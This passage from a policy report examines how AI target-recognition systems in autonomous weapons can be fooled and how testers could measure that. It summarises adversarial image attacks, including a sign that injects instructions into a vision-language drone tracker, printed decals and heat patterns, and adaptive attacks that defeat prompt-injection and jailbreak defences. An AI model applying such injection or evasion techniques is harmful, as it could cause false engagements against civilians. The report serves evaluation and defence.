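Developers train a classifier by showing it labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The classifier learns to use whatever predicts the label in those images, which need not be the turret or tracks that a person would look for. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), for example, exploits the fact that target-recognition software for radar images relies partly on the background. If most of the training images of one tank came from one field, the texture of that field helps to identify the tank.

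In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of these hidden features carry real information. They made faint changes to photographs so that a classifier mistook each one for something else, such as a dog for a cat, and then labelled each photograph as what the classifier had mistaken it for. To a person, the photographs simply looked mislabelled. But a second classifier, trained only on them, correctly recognised about 63 per cent of ordinary photographs, when guessing among the ten classes would have scored 10 per cent. The faint patterns help to tell dogs from cats, so a classifier that learned to ignore them might do worse on a normal test.

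Many faint changes to an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a crude classifier multiplies each value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a tank score. If an attacker shifts every value by 1 per cent of the brightness range in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness. A discriminator could therefore pass a million tests with random noise and still fail against a change of the same size chosen by an attacker.

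The search is easiest for an attacker with a full copy of the software. Without one, the attacker can design the change on other models. That change often also fools the discriminator, because models trained on similar data learn similar features.

### Altered image files

The simplest experiments change the image file directly. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on ten commercial frontier models. They prepared the changes using freely available image models, without querying the commercial ones. People would hardly notice the changes, but they made the commercial models describe a different scene chosen by the researchers 77 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 77 per cent for GPT-5.4, 81 per cent for Gemini 3.1 and 82 per cent for Claude 4.6.

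An older attack that used the same freely available models succeeded against those three commercial models only 29, 38 and 43 per cent of the time. The commercial models had not changed between the two attacks; only the attack had improved. A tester who used the older attack on GPT-5.4 would have underestimated its weakness by more than half.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through the three companies' ordinary chat pages, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such alterations succeed. Newer versions of all these models have since come out, and the results may not apply to them. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered aerial and satellite images and steered both general-purpose and specialised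 models towards a false description, without access to the models' internal workings.

These results have little bearing on a missile that uses its own camera, because the enemy would have to get into the weapon's electronics to change the image file. They matter more for a general-purpose model that also processes pictures from outside sources, such as photographs from social media or an informant, because the enemy can supply those files.

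### Words in the picture

A model that can read text may also follow that text as an instruction. *CHAI* (2025) tested this on software that lets a drone find and follow a car described in words. In the test scenario, police are looking for a missing patrol car, and the attacker puts a sign on a different car. The attacker could submit pictures to the model and see its answers, but could not inspect its internal workings.

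When GPT-4o made the final choice, the software picked the wrong car in 91 per cent of images that were not used to design the sign, and in none when the sign was absent. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the sign raised the error rate from 15 to 67 per cent. The researchers attributed the difference to GPT-4o's better reading ability. Most of this evidence comes from signs that the researchers inserted into images digitally, though they also tried printed signs on a small robot vehicle. GPT-4o is several generations old, so the 91 per cent figure is a poor guide to current models.

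For a weapon, the equivalent would be a sign that causes a false engagement by getting a civilian car classified as the target. A specialised classifier would probably be unaffected by the words, since it can't read. Developers could instruct a general-purpose model to ignore writing, but it would then also ignore words that identify protected vehicles, such as "ambulance".

### Printed patterns on model vehicles

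A printed pattern has to fool the software even after the printer, the light and the camera have altered it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a decal for the top of a vehicle to hide the vehicle from a drone overhead. They had full copies of two of the models they attacked: a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle, and a detector, which draws a box around the vehicle.

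In simulation, the decal defeated the segmentation model 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. It barely worked on the detectors at any height. The researchers also tested an ordinary decal of the same size, which accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent successes against detectors. Without that comparison, they could not have known that the effect came largely from covering part of the vehicle rather than from the pattern.

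The researchers then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match a drone's view. The decal worked in none of the 21 photographs taken within the simulated range of heights. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 13.3 per cent, which does not rule out the 12.1 per cent that the simulation predicted. That bound may be too low, because the 21 photographs came from only seven poses. If the decal either works in every photograph of a pose or fails in every one, there were effectively seven trials, and the bound is about 35 per cent.

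### Heat and radar

Thermal images don't record printed colours, but an enemy can use clothing or covers to change how heat appears in them. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) dressed eight volunteers in clothing with a heat pattern designed against YOLOv9, a detector they had a full copy of. They filmed them with a thermal camera from 3, 5 and 7 metres.

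| Clothing | People missed indoors | People missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Random heat pattern | 27% | 23% |
| Designed heat pattern | 80% | 77% |

The random pattern tripled or nearly tripled the miss rate, and the design added more than 50 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the effect would weaken in hot weather, when the pattern is close to body temperature. The distances tested are also very short for a weapon.

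*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) tested a longer range. A person carrying a piece of heat-blocking material, cut into a shape designed to fool the detector, walked towards a thermal camera, from 45 metres away to 15. The table gives the share of images in which the detector missed the person, at three decision thresholds.

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
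|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

Unlike the decal, the shape worked best at long range, probably because an outline remains visible at distances where fine detail does not. As the person came closer, the camera picked up more of the body and the detector's performance recovered.

The threshold mattered even more. At 35 to 45 metres, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the miss rate from 92 to 10 per cent, so the same trick could be described as 92 or 10 per cent effective. On a weapon, this defence would also cause more false engagements, as in the invented example of camouflaged tanks, so neither figure means much without the false-engagement rate at that threshold.

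According to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a synthetic aperture radar system, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. In the paper's simulation, an attacker with a full copy of the classifier placed a few metal reflectors on and around the target. The classifier was wrong 99 per cent of the time if the attacker knew the direction the radar would view the target from, and 69 per cent of the time if not.

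Older forms of radar deception don't depend on machine learning. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes jammers that record a radar's pulses and send back altered copies to create false targets. A classifier that receives a nearly perfect false echo may analyse it correctly and still be wrong about what is there.

### Real cars filmed from the air

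In the most realistic of these experiments on overhead imagery, Woo and Lee (2026, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*) put printed patterns on the roofs of three real cars or on the ground around them, then filmed the cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60. They had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which is an old model.

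Pasting the roof pattern into images digitally cut the detector's average precision, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, from 56 to 6 per cent. A random pattern cut it to 20 per cent. Outdoors, the printed patterns reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. If a car normally scored 0.9 and the detection threshold was 0.5, the detector would miss it at the lower end of that range, where it would score 0.18, but still detect it at the upper end, where it would score about 0.68. The outdoor results are averages of confidence, so they do not give a miss rate.

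The best position for the pattern also differed between the digital and outdoor tests. Patterns around the car reduced confidence most in the digital test, by 86 per cent, but roof patterns generally worked better outdoors. A red team that relied on the digital test would have brought the less effective pattern to the range.

No public experiment of this kind seems to have tested the seeker of a weapon in service. The Pentagon may have unpublished results, and DARPA, its research agency, has a programme called SABER for attacking military AI systems as an enemy would. Public experiments show that physical attacks on learned detectors can work well at tens of metres when the attacker has a copy of the software, but that their success varies enormously with distance, threshold and model. These experiments give no basis for estimating an error rate at several kilometres.

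### What happened to the defences

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. Other defences clean the image before the model classifies it, add randomness or try to detect tampering.

Many defences looked excellent until researchers attacked them properly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by confusing the method attackers usually use to search for a weakness, without removing the weakness itself. The three researchers used a different search to defeat six of those completely and the seventh partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences and got around them all, although the developers had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

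This can happen without bad faith, as the decal study shows. A decal that Shrestha and colleagues had designed against one particular model succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, hardly more often than an ordinary decal. They checked the search used to design it and found that the search had not been working. After they repaired it, the new decal succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time. The model was still fairly resistant, but without the check they could have mistaken a fault in the attack for immunity created by the model's design.

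The pattern has continued with language models. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against planted instructions and against prompts that get round a model's safety training. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A general-purpose discriminator that reads messages would need defences of this type.

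Defences for models that read images are at an earlier stage. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success, in a test with 100 images, against strong attacks that researchers had prepared on other models. This result is useful mainly for judging the threat from an enemy who reuses existing attacks, and the jump from 29 to 77 per cent against GPT-5.4 shows how quickly existing attacks can become a poor guide.

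Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests image classifiers against a standard set of strong attacks. In its best-known test, the classifier sorts small pictures into ten classes, and the attacker may change each brightness value by about 3 per cent of the range. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with about 94 per cent on untouched pictures. They estimated that people would level off at around 90 per cent under attack. This was real progress, but the classifier still got about one picture in four wrong, even though the pictures were simple and the changes faint. The sample reliability claim allows only one false engagement in 1,000 attacks.

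There is no equivalent ranking for military sensors. *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), recommends that researchers and armies develop an open robustness benchmark between 2027 and 2029.

### A mathematical guarantee and its size

Some defences come with a proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed, whatever method the attacker uses. The best-known is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common result.

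Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Let *p*_A be a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote, and *p*_B an upper limit on the runner-up's share. No change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the winner, where

> *R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

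With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. If the attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, each value moves by 0.3 per cent of the brightness range, which nobody would see. The guarantee is valuable against attackers who alter files because it holds against every search method, including methods not yet invented.

A physical change is much larger. Suppose a decal covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of its 1,200 brightness values by 30 per cent of the range. The size of the change is 0.3 × √1,200, or about 10.4, which is nine times *R*. To cover it with the same shares of the vote, the developers would need noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5, several times the whole range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything through that much noise. Using more noisy copies does not help much.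 If 1,000 copies all agree, *p*_A is about 0.997 by the rule of three, and *R* is 1.4. If 100,000 agree, *R* is still only 2.0.

Other methods give guarantees against a patch, which is closer than a faint change to what a weapon would face. In 2022 Chong Xiang and colleagues described one that guaranteed the right answer for 62 per cent of images in a standard collection, wherever the attacker placed a square covering 2 per cent of the image. But the decal in the study by Shrestha and colleagues covered about 18 per cent of a truck. If the truck filled a third of the image, the decal would cover about 6 per cent of the image, three times the area of that square.

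Smoothing also guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is right. If the classifier wrongly classifies a plywood tank as a real one, a large *R* means it will make the same mistake on slightly altered pictures of the plywood.

### More sensors, more views and larger models

Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that a real weapon has advantages over a classifier given a single image. It moves, it can withhold a decision, it may have several sensors, and it may run a much larger model than the detectors in these experiments did.

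A second sensor helps against an enemy who has prepared for only one. The clothing in the thermal experiment looked ordinary on a visible-light camera, so a weapon with both kinds of camera would probably have detected the wearer. However, Zhu and colleagues list several physical attacks designed to defeat visible-light and infrared detectors together, including some of their own.

The benefit also depends on how the weapon combines its sensors. For example, a trick might fool the thermal camera 80 per cent of the time and, independently, the ordinary camera 10 per cent of the time, whether the enemy is hiding a tank or disguising a bus as one.

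| The weapon attacks when | Enemy succeeds in hiding a tank | Enemy succeeds in making a bus look like a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors report a tank | 82% | 8% |
| Either sensor reports a tank | 8% | 82% |

An enemy who can fool one of two sensors can hide a tank if the system requires both to agree, or get a bus attacked if it accepts a report from either. A more elaborate rule might reduce this trade-off, but a claim that fusion reduces deception to 8 per cent is incomplete unless the supplier specifies whether that means hiding real targets or creating false ones.

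Changing the viewpoint is the defence with the best experimental support. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, all 24 succeeded. A single printable decal designed to work on all vehicles from all positions succeeded on 10 of the same images. Over a larger set of simulated images, the decal's success rate fell from 29 per cent when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. In the radar simulation, the attacker's success rate was 30 percentage points lower when the viewing direction was unknown.

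These gains are largest against an enemy who has prepared for only one view. The thermal clothing, designed to work from all sides, fooled the detector at 5 metres more than 77 per cent of the time from every angle the researchers tried. Several radars in different places can also expose a false echo that looks right from only one of them. Calatrava and colleagues review many methods based on this idea, but also describe jammers that cooperate to deceive a whole network. Air defences may keep away a weapon that relies on moving closer, as they kept pilots high over Kosovo.

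A weapon that declines to classify unfamiliar objects should make fewer accidental false engagements, for example when it meets a farm machine that was not in its training images. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, combine several classifiers that identify aircraft from their movements. When the classifiers conflict, the system reports that the object could be any of several types instead of picking one. It identified the correct type from among eight 88 per cent of the time, in data that the researchers had generated. That figure does not show how often the system would withhold judgement on an aircraft deliberately flying like something else.

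Rejecting unfamiliar inputs has worked poorly against deliberate attackers. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Rejection also makes a tank easier to hide, because the enemy only has to make it look strange rather than like a lorry. It is unlikely to catch a good dummy, which resembles the tanks in the training images.

The evidence on whether larger models are harder to fool is mixed. In the simulated decal tests, the attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time against a small segmentation model and under 2 per cent of the time against a larger one from the same family. But the researchers had designed the decal against the small model, so the difference may show only that the attack transferred poorly to another model. Nie and colleagues attacked frontier models far larger than either, without having a copy of them, and the models were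 still wrong about three-quarters of the time.

Extra reasoning time was not a reliable defence in that study and sometimes made the errors worse. OpenAI researchers had reported in early 2025 that longer reasoning usually made models harder to fool, but they tested mostly text attacks. Both findings could be right, because a model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice a suspicious instruction, but if its image encoder has already mistaken a panda for a dog, it may just reason from that mistake.

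## How weapons testers could produce the evidence

Public experiments on fooling learned detectors have mostly used short distances and old models. Weapons testers can go further, because they have the actual seeker, real vehicles to point it at, and land where a red team (people authorised to play the enemy and try to defeat the system) can set out decoys. They work in stages, from testing the software alone to monitoring the weapon in war, and a later stage may reveal a trick that an earlier one missed.

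### What each stage can reveal about deception

In component tests, the developer runs the classifier alone on stored images, perhaps millions, including some that show known decoys or digitally added patterns. These tests find many faults cheaply, but they cover only tricks that someone has already photographed or simulated. They can also mislead, as Woo and Lee's digital test did about where best to place a pattern.

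In developmental tests, engineers mount the software and its real sensor on a drone and fly it over a range. They learn whether a net or a heater still fools the software when seen through the real camera. But they usually know where the decoys are, and their job is to fix the failures they find. After a few rounds of fixes, the software may have improved only against the decoys used in those tests.

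In an operational test, typical soldiers use the whole weapon in realistic conditions. If the opposing side hides its plans, testers can also see how people respond to deception, for example by lowering the threshold after the weapon has missed several tanks. But operational tests are short and usually include too few scenes to measure the rate of a rare error.

Once the weapon is in service, the enemy has a strong motive to deceive it and may use tricks that no tester thought of. Monitoring can reveal these tricks, but only if someone establishes what the weapon actually hit, as Haun eventually did at the barn.

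### The Pentagon's manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main rules for operational testing of military AI. It also covers live-fire tests, which examine whether a system can survive enemy action and do enough damage to its target. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to 10 July 2026, still includes the manual and shows no amendments.

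The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. Only the testers have the fourth, the independent test data, which must have no examples in common with the other sets and must include cases unlike the training data. This protects well against a developer who tunes the software to the test, but less well against new enemy methods, because the manual tells testers to use "pre-existing scenarios", such as those for defence planning. The protection also weakens if developers learn which scenes the model failed on, since they can tune it to those scenes before the next test.

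Under the manual, testers "may" examine how the model performs under adversarial attack, but live-fire tests "must" include counter-AI techniques. The manual lists data poisoning (corrupting the data the model learns from), interrogation (querying the model to learn about it), evasion (deceiving it) and extraction (retrieving information with AI techniques). It does not specify how many attacks to try, what the attackers should know or how much they may spend, so a team could arguably comply by testing each technique for one afternoon.

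The manual also sets no error rate, confidence level or minimum number of scenes. This is understandable, because it covers everything from small drones to missile defence, but it means each programme chooses its own figures. The measures it requires include precision, the share of objects classified as targets that are targets, and recall, the share of real targets that the model finds. A recall of 70 per cent means the model misses 3 in 10 targets. Precision is harder to use, because it counts an attack on a decoy and an attack on a bus as the same mistake. It also depends on how many targets are present, as in the two-roads example.

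The largest gap is that the manual excludes generative AI, the kind of model the dispute began over, until test procedures for it "mature". In February 2026 the Department therefore had no procedure in this manual for showing that Claude, a generative model, was reliable enough, even if Anthropic had specified an error rate.

Two guidebooks on developmental testing followed in 2025. The one on AI-enabled systems appeared on 27 February, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. The other, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that black-box components, whose workings testers cannot inspect, lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". A discriminator that recognises ten kinds of dummy tank may therefore fail on an eleventh that looks much the same to a person.

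The autonomous-systems guidebook recommends adversarial testing, automated searches for unusual cases, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking a safety claim to its evidence. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor can override the main software. A monitor can reliably stop attacks outside a marked area. It would be less useful for preventing an attack on a dummy tank inside the area, unless it had a sensor that the dummy did not fool.

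The guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it does not cover software that recommends targets to people. Shoker and Dorsey worry about this software, and CSIS wants to count it as a weapon system.

### DARPA's red team

Testers who want to follow these rules need a red team that knows how to attack military AI outdoors. DARPA is trying to build one through SABER, which concentrates on attacks. An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, worked mainly on defences and on shared software for testing them.

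Bastian (2025), an Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said in a slide presentation that it starts from the premise that attacks on AI models "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so nobody knows how much risk they pose to weapons in use. The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that researchers usually control the input exactly and have a full copy of the model. On a battlefield, an attacker would have to cope with changing light, weather, glare and viewing angles. The tests of heat-pattern clothing and printed car-roof patterns are consistent with this premise, since they took place outside a laboratory but not in anything like a battle. The premise covers only attacks aimed at AI models, because ordinary decoys have worked in many wars.

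The SABER red team combines physical tricks, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. For example, it might hack into a network to steal a copy of the model, use the copy to design a printed pattern that fools the vehicle's camera, and jam a second sensor so that the vehicle has to rely on that camera. Most academic studies test only one of these steps.

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a rotary-wing drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The call for proposals ruled out handing over passwords or model weights in advance, but DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on SABER added that the experiments would include several levels of access, from white-box, where the team can see inside the model, to "hidden-box". Comparing results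 across these levels would show how much an enemy would gain by capturing a weapon, which anyone writing a threat model needs to know.

DARPA scores the red team by its effectiveness, *R*:

> *R* = 1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants *R* to rise by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

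An attack can score better on this measure while doing less damage. Suppose the weights are equal, and an early attack halves the vehicle's speed (*P* = 0.5) with *T* and *C* both at 0.8, giving an *R* of about 1.43. A later attack slows the vehicle by only a fifth (*P* = 0.8), but *T* and *C* fall to 0.35, so *R* rises to 2, which meets the 40 per cent goal. DARPA has good reason to reward cheap, quick attacks, since an enemy can use them more often. But anyone judging a weapon from the results would need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

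SABER's results will not directly give a rate of false engagements, because a strike drone that attacked a bus and one that attacked nothing would both count as mission failures. Like the manual, SABER leaves out generative models.

No results from the exercises seem to be public as of early December 2026, and given the schedule, it is probably too early to expect many. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DARPA planned four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the schedule began in February, that exercise would end in about March 2027 and the second in about December 2027. Contractors also need DARPA's approval to publish anything, so outsiders may see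 only part of the results.

### A trial that could support the claim

The sample claim is that the drone over farmland will make no more than 1 false engagement per 1,000 attacks and miss no more than 3 in 10 targets, against an enemy who has never possessed the weapon. A trial to test this claim must count both kinds of error.

In the trial, the drone carries its normal sensors and software but no warhead, and it records what it would have attacked. The test range contains real military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys. A custodian independent of the developer and the buyer puts a position recorder on every object and keeps a list of what each one is. The operators and developers do not see that list until the custodian has all the drone's decisions.

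The custodian also writes down the scoring rule before the first flight. An attack counts if the tank score is above the threshold at the last moment when the weapon could still break off. A sensor fault that stops the drone from attacking a real target counts as a miss. Nobody may drop all or part of a flight after seeing the result, as the contractors did with the missile-defence test IFT-1A.

The red team may use any method that the threat model allows, within a fixed budget. It earns a bonus for every success, with the largest for getting the drone to attack a civilian vehicle. The team never sees the scores or the software, but after each round it learns which objects the drone attacked, because an enemy watching the battlefield would find that out too.

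The red team has four rounds of 100 scenes each to search for tricks. In a fifth round, the testers measure its best tricks on new scenes. They need the extra round because the best result in a search is partly luck. If the team tried ten tricks ten times each, and each trick had a 20 per cent chance of working on any try, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one worked four or more times. The developer may not change the software between rounds, since the measurements would then apply to a different system.

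**The number of scenes.** Suppose 1 vehicle in 10 is a real target and the enemy disguises 1 civilian vehicle in 100 as a target. Then 1,000 vehicles include 100 targets, 891 ordinary civilian vehicles and 9 disguised ones. At the highest permitted miss rate, a weapon attacks 70 of the targets, so the claim allows only about 0.07 false engagements per 1,000 vehicles, or 1 in about 12,800 civilian vehicles. By the zero-failure formula, the testers need about 38,475 independent encounters with civilian vehicles, 1 in 100 of them disguised, with no attacks. The sample claim doesn't limit wasted engagements, so the table adds a limit of 1 decoy in 2.

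| Object in the scene | Independent scenes | Most errors allowed | What a pass shows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civilian vehicle | 38,090 | 0 attacked | At most 1 in 12,700 attacked |
| Civilian vehicle disguised by the red team | 385 | 0 attacked | At most 1 in 129 attacked |
| Decoy | 100 | 41 attacked | At most 1 in 2 attacked |
| Real target in the open | 100 | 22 missed | At most 3 in 10 missed |
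| Real target hidden by the red team | 100 | 22 missed | At most 3 in 10 missed |

Attacks on decoys should not count towards the 1,000 attacks in the claim. If they did, a weapon that wasted more missiles on them would appear safer for civilians.

The testers need many ordinary vehicles, which unarmed drones could film on country roads in peacetime. If each flight passes 200 vehicles and the correlation between vehicles on the same flight is only 0.01, the testers need three times as many vehicles as they would with no correlation, or about 114,000 vehicles on 570 flights. Ten drones each flying twice a day would finish in about a month.

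The red team's scenes take longer. The last round has 685 scenes on the range, and the search rounds add 400. If the teams can set up 20 different scenes a day, that takes about 11 working weeks. DARPA promises at least seven days for each SABER experiment, and seven days at that pace would provide 140 scenes. Even with no errors, that many scenes would show only that the error rate is no more than about 1 in 47.

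A pass would support the claim for that kind of countryside, in similar weather, against the tricks this red team found. The result also depends on the assumed mix of vehicles. For each additional percentage point of civilian vehicles that the enemy might disguise, the testers need another 385 clean scenes. On a road where only 1 vehicle in 1,000 is a target, they would need more than 4 million clean encounters. If the testers report deceived and undeceived cases separately, a commander can recalculate the risk for a different mix without a new trial. A commander might also lower the weapon's threshold to find camouflaged tanks. The custodian can rerun the recordings at the lower threshold to see how many civilian vehicles the weapon would then attack.

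For a general-purpose model, the red team would also forge messages and documents. The testers would have to place each false message in a believable scene, which makes every scene more work to prepare. They would also have to freeze the wording of the model's instructions along with the software.

### Obstacles to running such a trial

Armies classify much of what they know about enemy decoys, so a red team without access to that intelligence may test the discriminator against the wrong ones. Publishing a list of the tricks that worked would also help the enemy. The testers could keep the tricks secret and still publish the scoring rule, the number of scenes and the errors of each kind, because none of these would help anyone build a decoy.

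Cost is less of a problem than in missile defence, because the trial needs no interceptors. The SABER contracts suggest that a specialist team costs a few million dollars. Most of the money would go on people and range time.

Range safety limits some of the red team's best methods. Strong jammers can disrupt aircraft navigation and mobile phones well beyond the range. Volunteers cannot safely drive in front of an armed weapon, so the testers would have to remove the warhead for those trials. They would still need a few live shots at remotely driven vehicles to check that the armed weapon behaves like the unarmed one.

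Another obstacle is that the testers depend on the programme they are testing. Under the manual, the programme manager gives them access to training data and the infrastructure for AI testing. The manager also sets up the "trusted agent" who helps look after the test data, although the testers have a say. Someone whose budget and schedule depend on a pass should not help choose that agent. An outside office could do it instead, most obviously the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E.

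### The state of the operational test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and failed tests of an anti-aircraft gun. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and DOT&E checks their plans and reports on the results to the Defense Secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), which put the previous total at 94. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a higher starting figure from GAO of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The office has since regained some staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 30 civilian posts in June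 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare section had 5 posts, compared with 19 before the cut.

In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), critics in Congress put the budget cut at almost 80 per cent. They want the cuts reversed, but they take most of their evidence from GAO. The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173. Some of its officers had to take on weapons in fields they did not know, and for about two months they had no access to a central database of test results.

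Many new weapons may never reach the office. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast acquisition routes, and GAO was concerned that the services might use such routes to avoid operational tests. An autonomous drone is a natural candidate for a fast route. The letter also complains that by 31 July the office's website no longer carried its unclassified annual reports, which are the kind of document that revealed the gaps in missile-defence testing. A Senate text would give the office a new duty over autonomous weapons, but this would be hard to carry out with five people covering land warfare.

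Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and he estimated that the cut would save $300 million a year. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, presents the reorganisation as a chance to align speed and innovation with soldiers' confidence in their weapons. Operational testing will continue because the services still have their own test agencies, but the cut mainly weakens the check by people who do not answer to the service buying the weapon. That check matters more than usual when a claim has to convince a sceptical company or a foreign ally.

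### Fielding first and testing in use

Supporters of faster fielding can argue that the decoys used in a long trial may be out of date by the time the report is ready. Excalibur shells lost nearly all their accuracy in six weeks, while the worked trial needs 11 weeks on the range alone. Delay also leaves soldiers facing tanks that the weapon could have destroyed. And only war tests the weapon against an enemy who is really trying to deceive it. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that cutting the test office could speed up fielding, though at the risk of losing independent oversight.

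The argument about speed is strong against a single large trial but weaker against testing in general, because later rounds can be small. After the main trial, a red team could copy a new decoy as soon as it appears at the front. If the team used the same materials to disguise civilian vehicles, 299 scenes without an attack would take about 15 days and show that the weapon attacks no more than 1 in 100 such vehicles. GAO, which criticised the effects of the cuts, also favours quicker testing, and in December 2025 it urged the Pentagon to involve testers from the start and to test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five, but had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to the letter from Congress.

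Use in war is a poor way to measure false engagements, because damage assessments often contain the same mistakes the weapon made. An army that fielded the weapon before testing its reliability would therefore get better evidence about wasted missiles and missed targets than about harm to civilians. The enemy could also recover crashed drones and study their software.

Armies could test the discriminator in combat by running it in the background on drones whose pilots still choose every target. The software would record what it would have attacked. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the places where the pilot and the software disagreed, and some where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Fifty drones with ten encounters a day each would produce 15,000 encounters in a month, in real weather and against real camouflage. But the enemy would be trying to fool the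 pilots, and would have little reason to prepare tricks against software that did not yet choose targets. The record would therefore be weakest on deception aimed at the software. An army that then let the software choose targets would need to start with a few weapons, far from civilians, and inspect every strike site it could reach.

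## Who could check the evidence, and how long it would stay valid

A trial like the one over farmland would produce recordings, a list of what each object actually was and a count of errors. Somebody then has to judge whether this evidence is good enough. The company that made the model may not have clearance to see classified trials. The armed service can see everything, but it wants the weapon, which could bias its judgment. The public, including people who live where the weapon will fly, sees neither the trial nor the model.

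### Four possible checkers

| Checker | What it could verify | What it would probably not see | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Which version is running, and how it behaves in the developer's own tests | Classified trials, intelligence on decoys, strike results | Income from a pass, or a reputation built on refusing |
| A government certifier | Trials, intelligence and combat records | Training data and the details of updates, unless the contract requires them | Pressure to field the weapon quickly |
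| A cleared independent evaluator | Most of the above, if the law and the contract give it access | Whatever the developer or the military holds back | Hope of further contracts, or fear of blame for a bad approval |
| Inspectors from other states | The weapon's behaviour in staged scenes | The code, secret decoys and most combat use | A rival's interest in finding weaknesses, or an ally's wish to avoid a quarrel |

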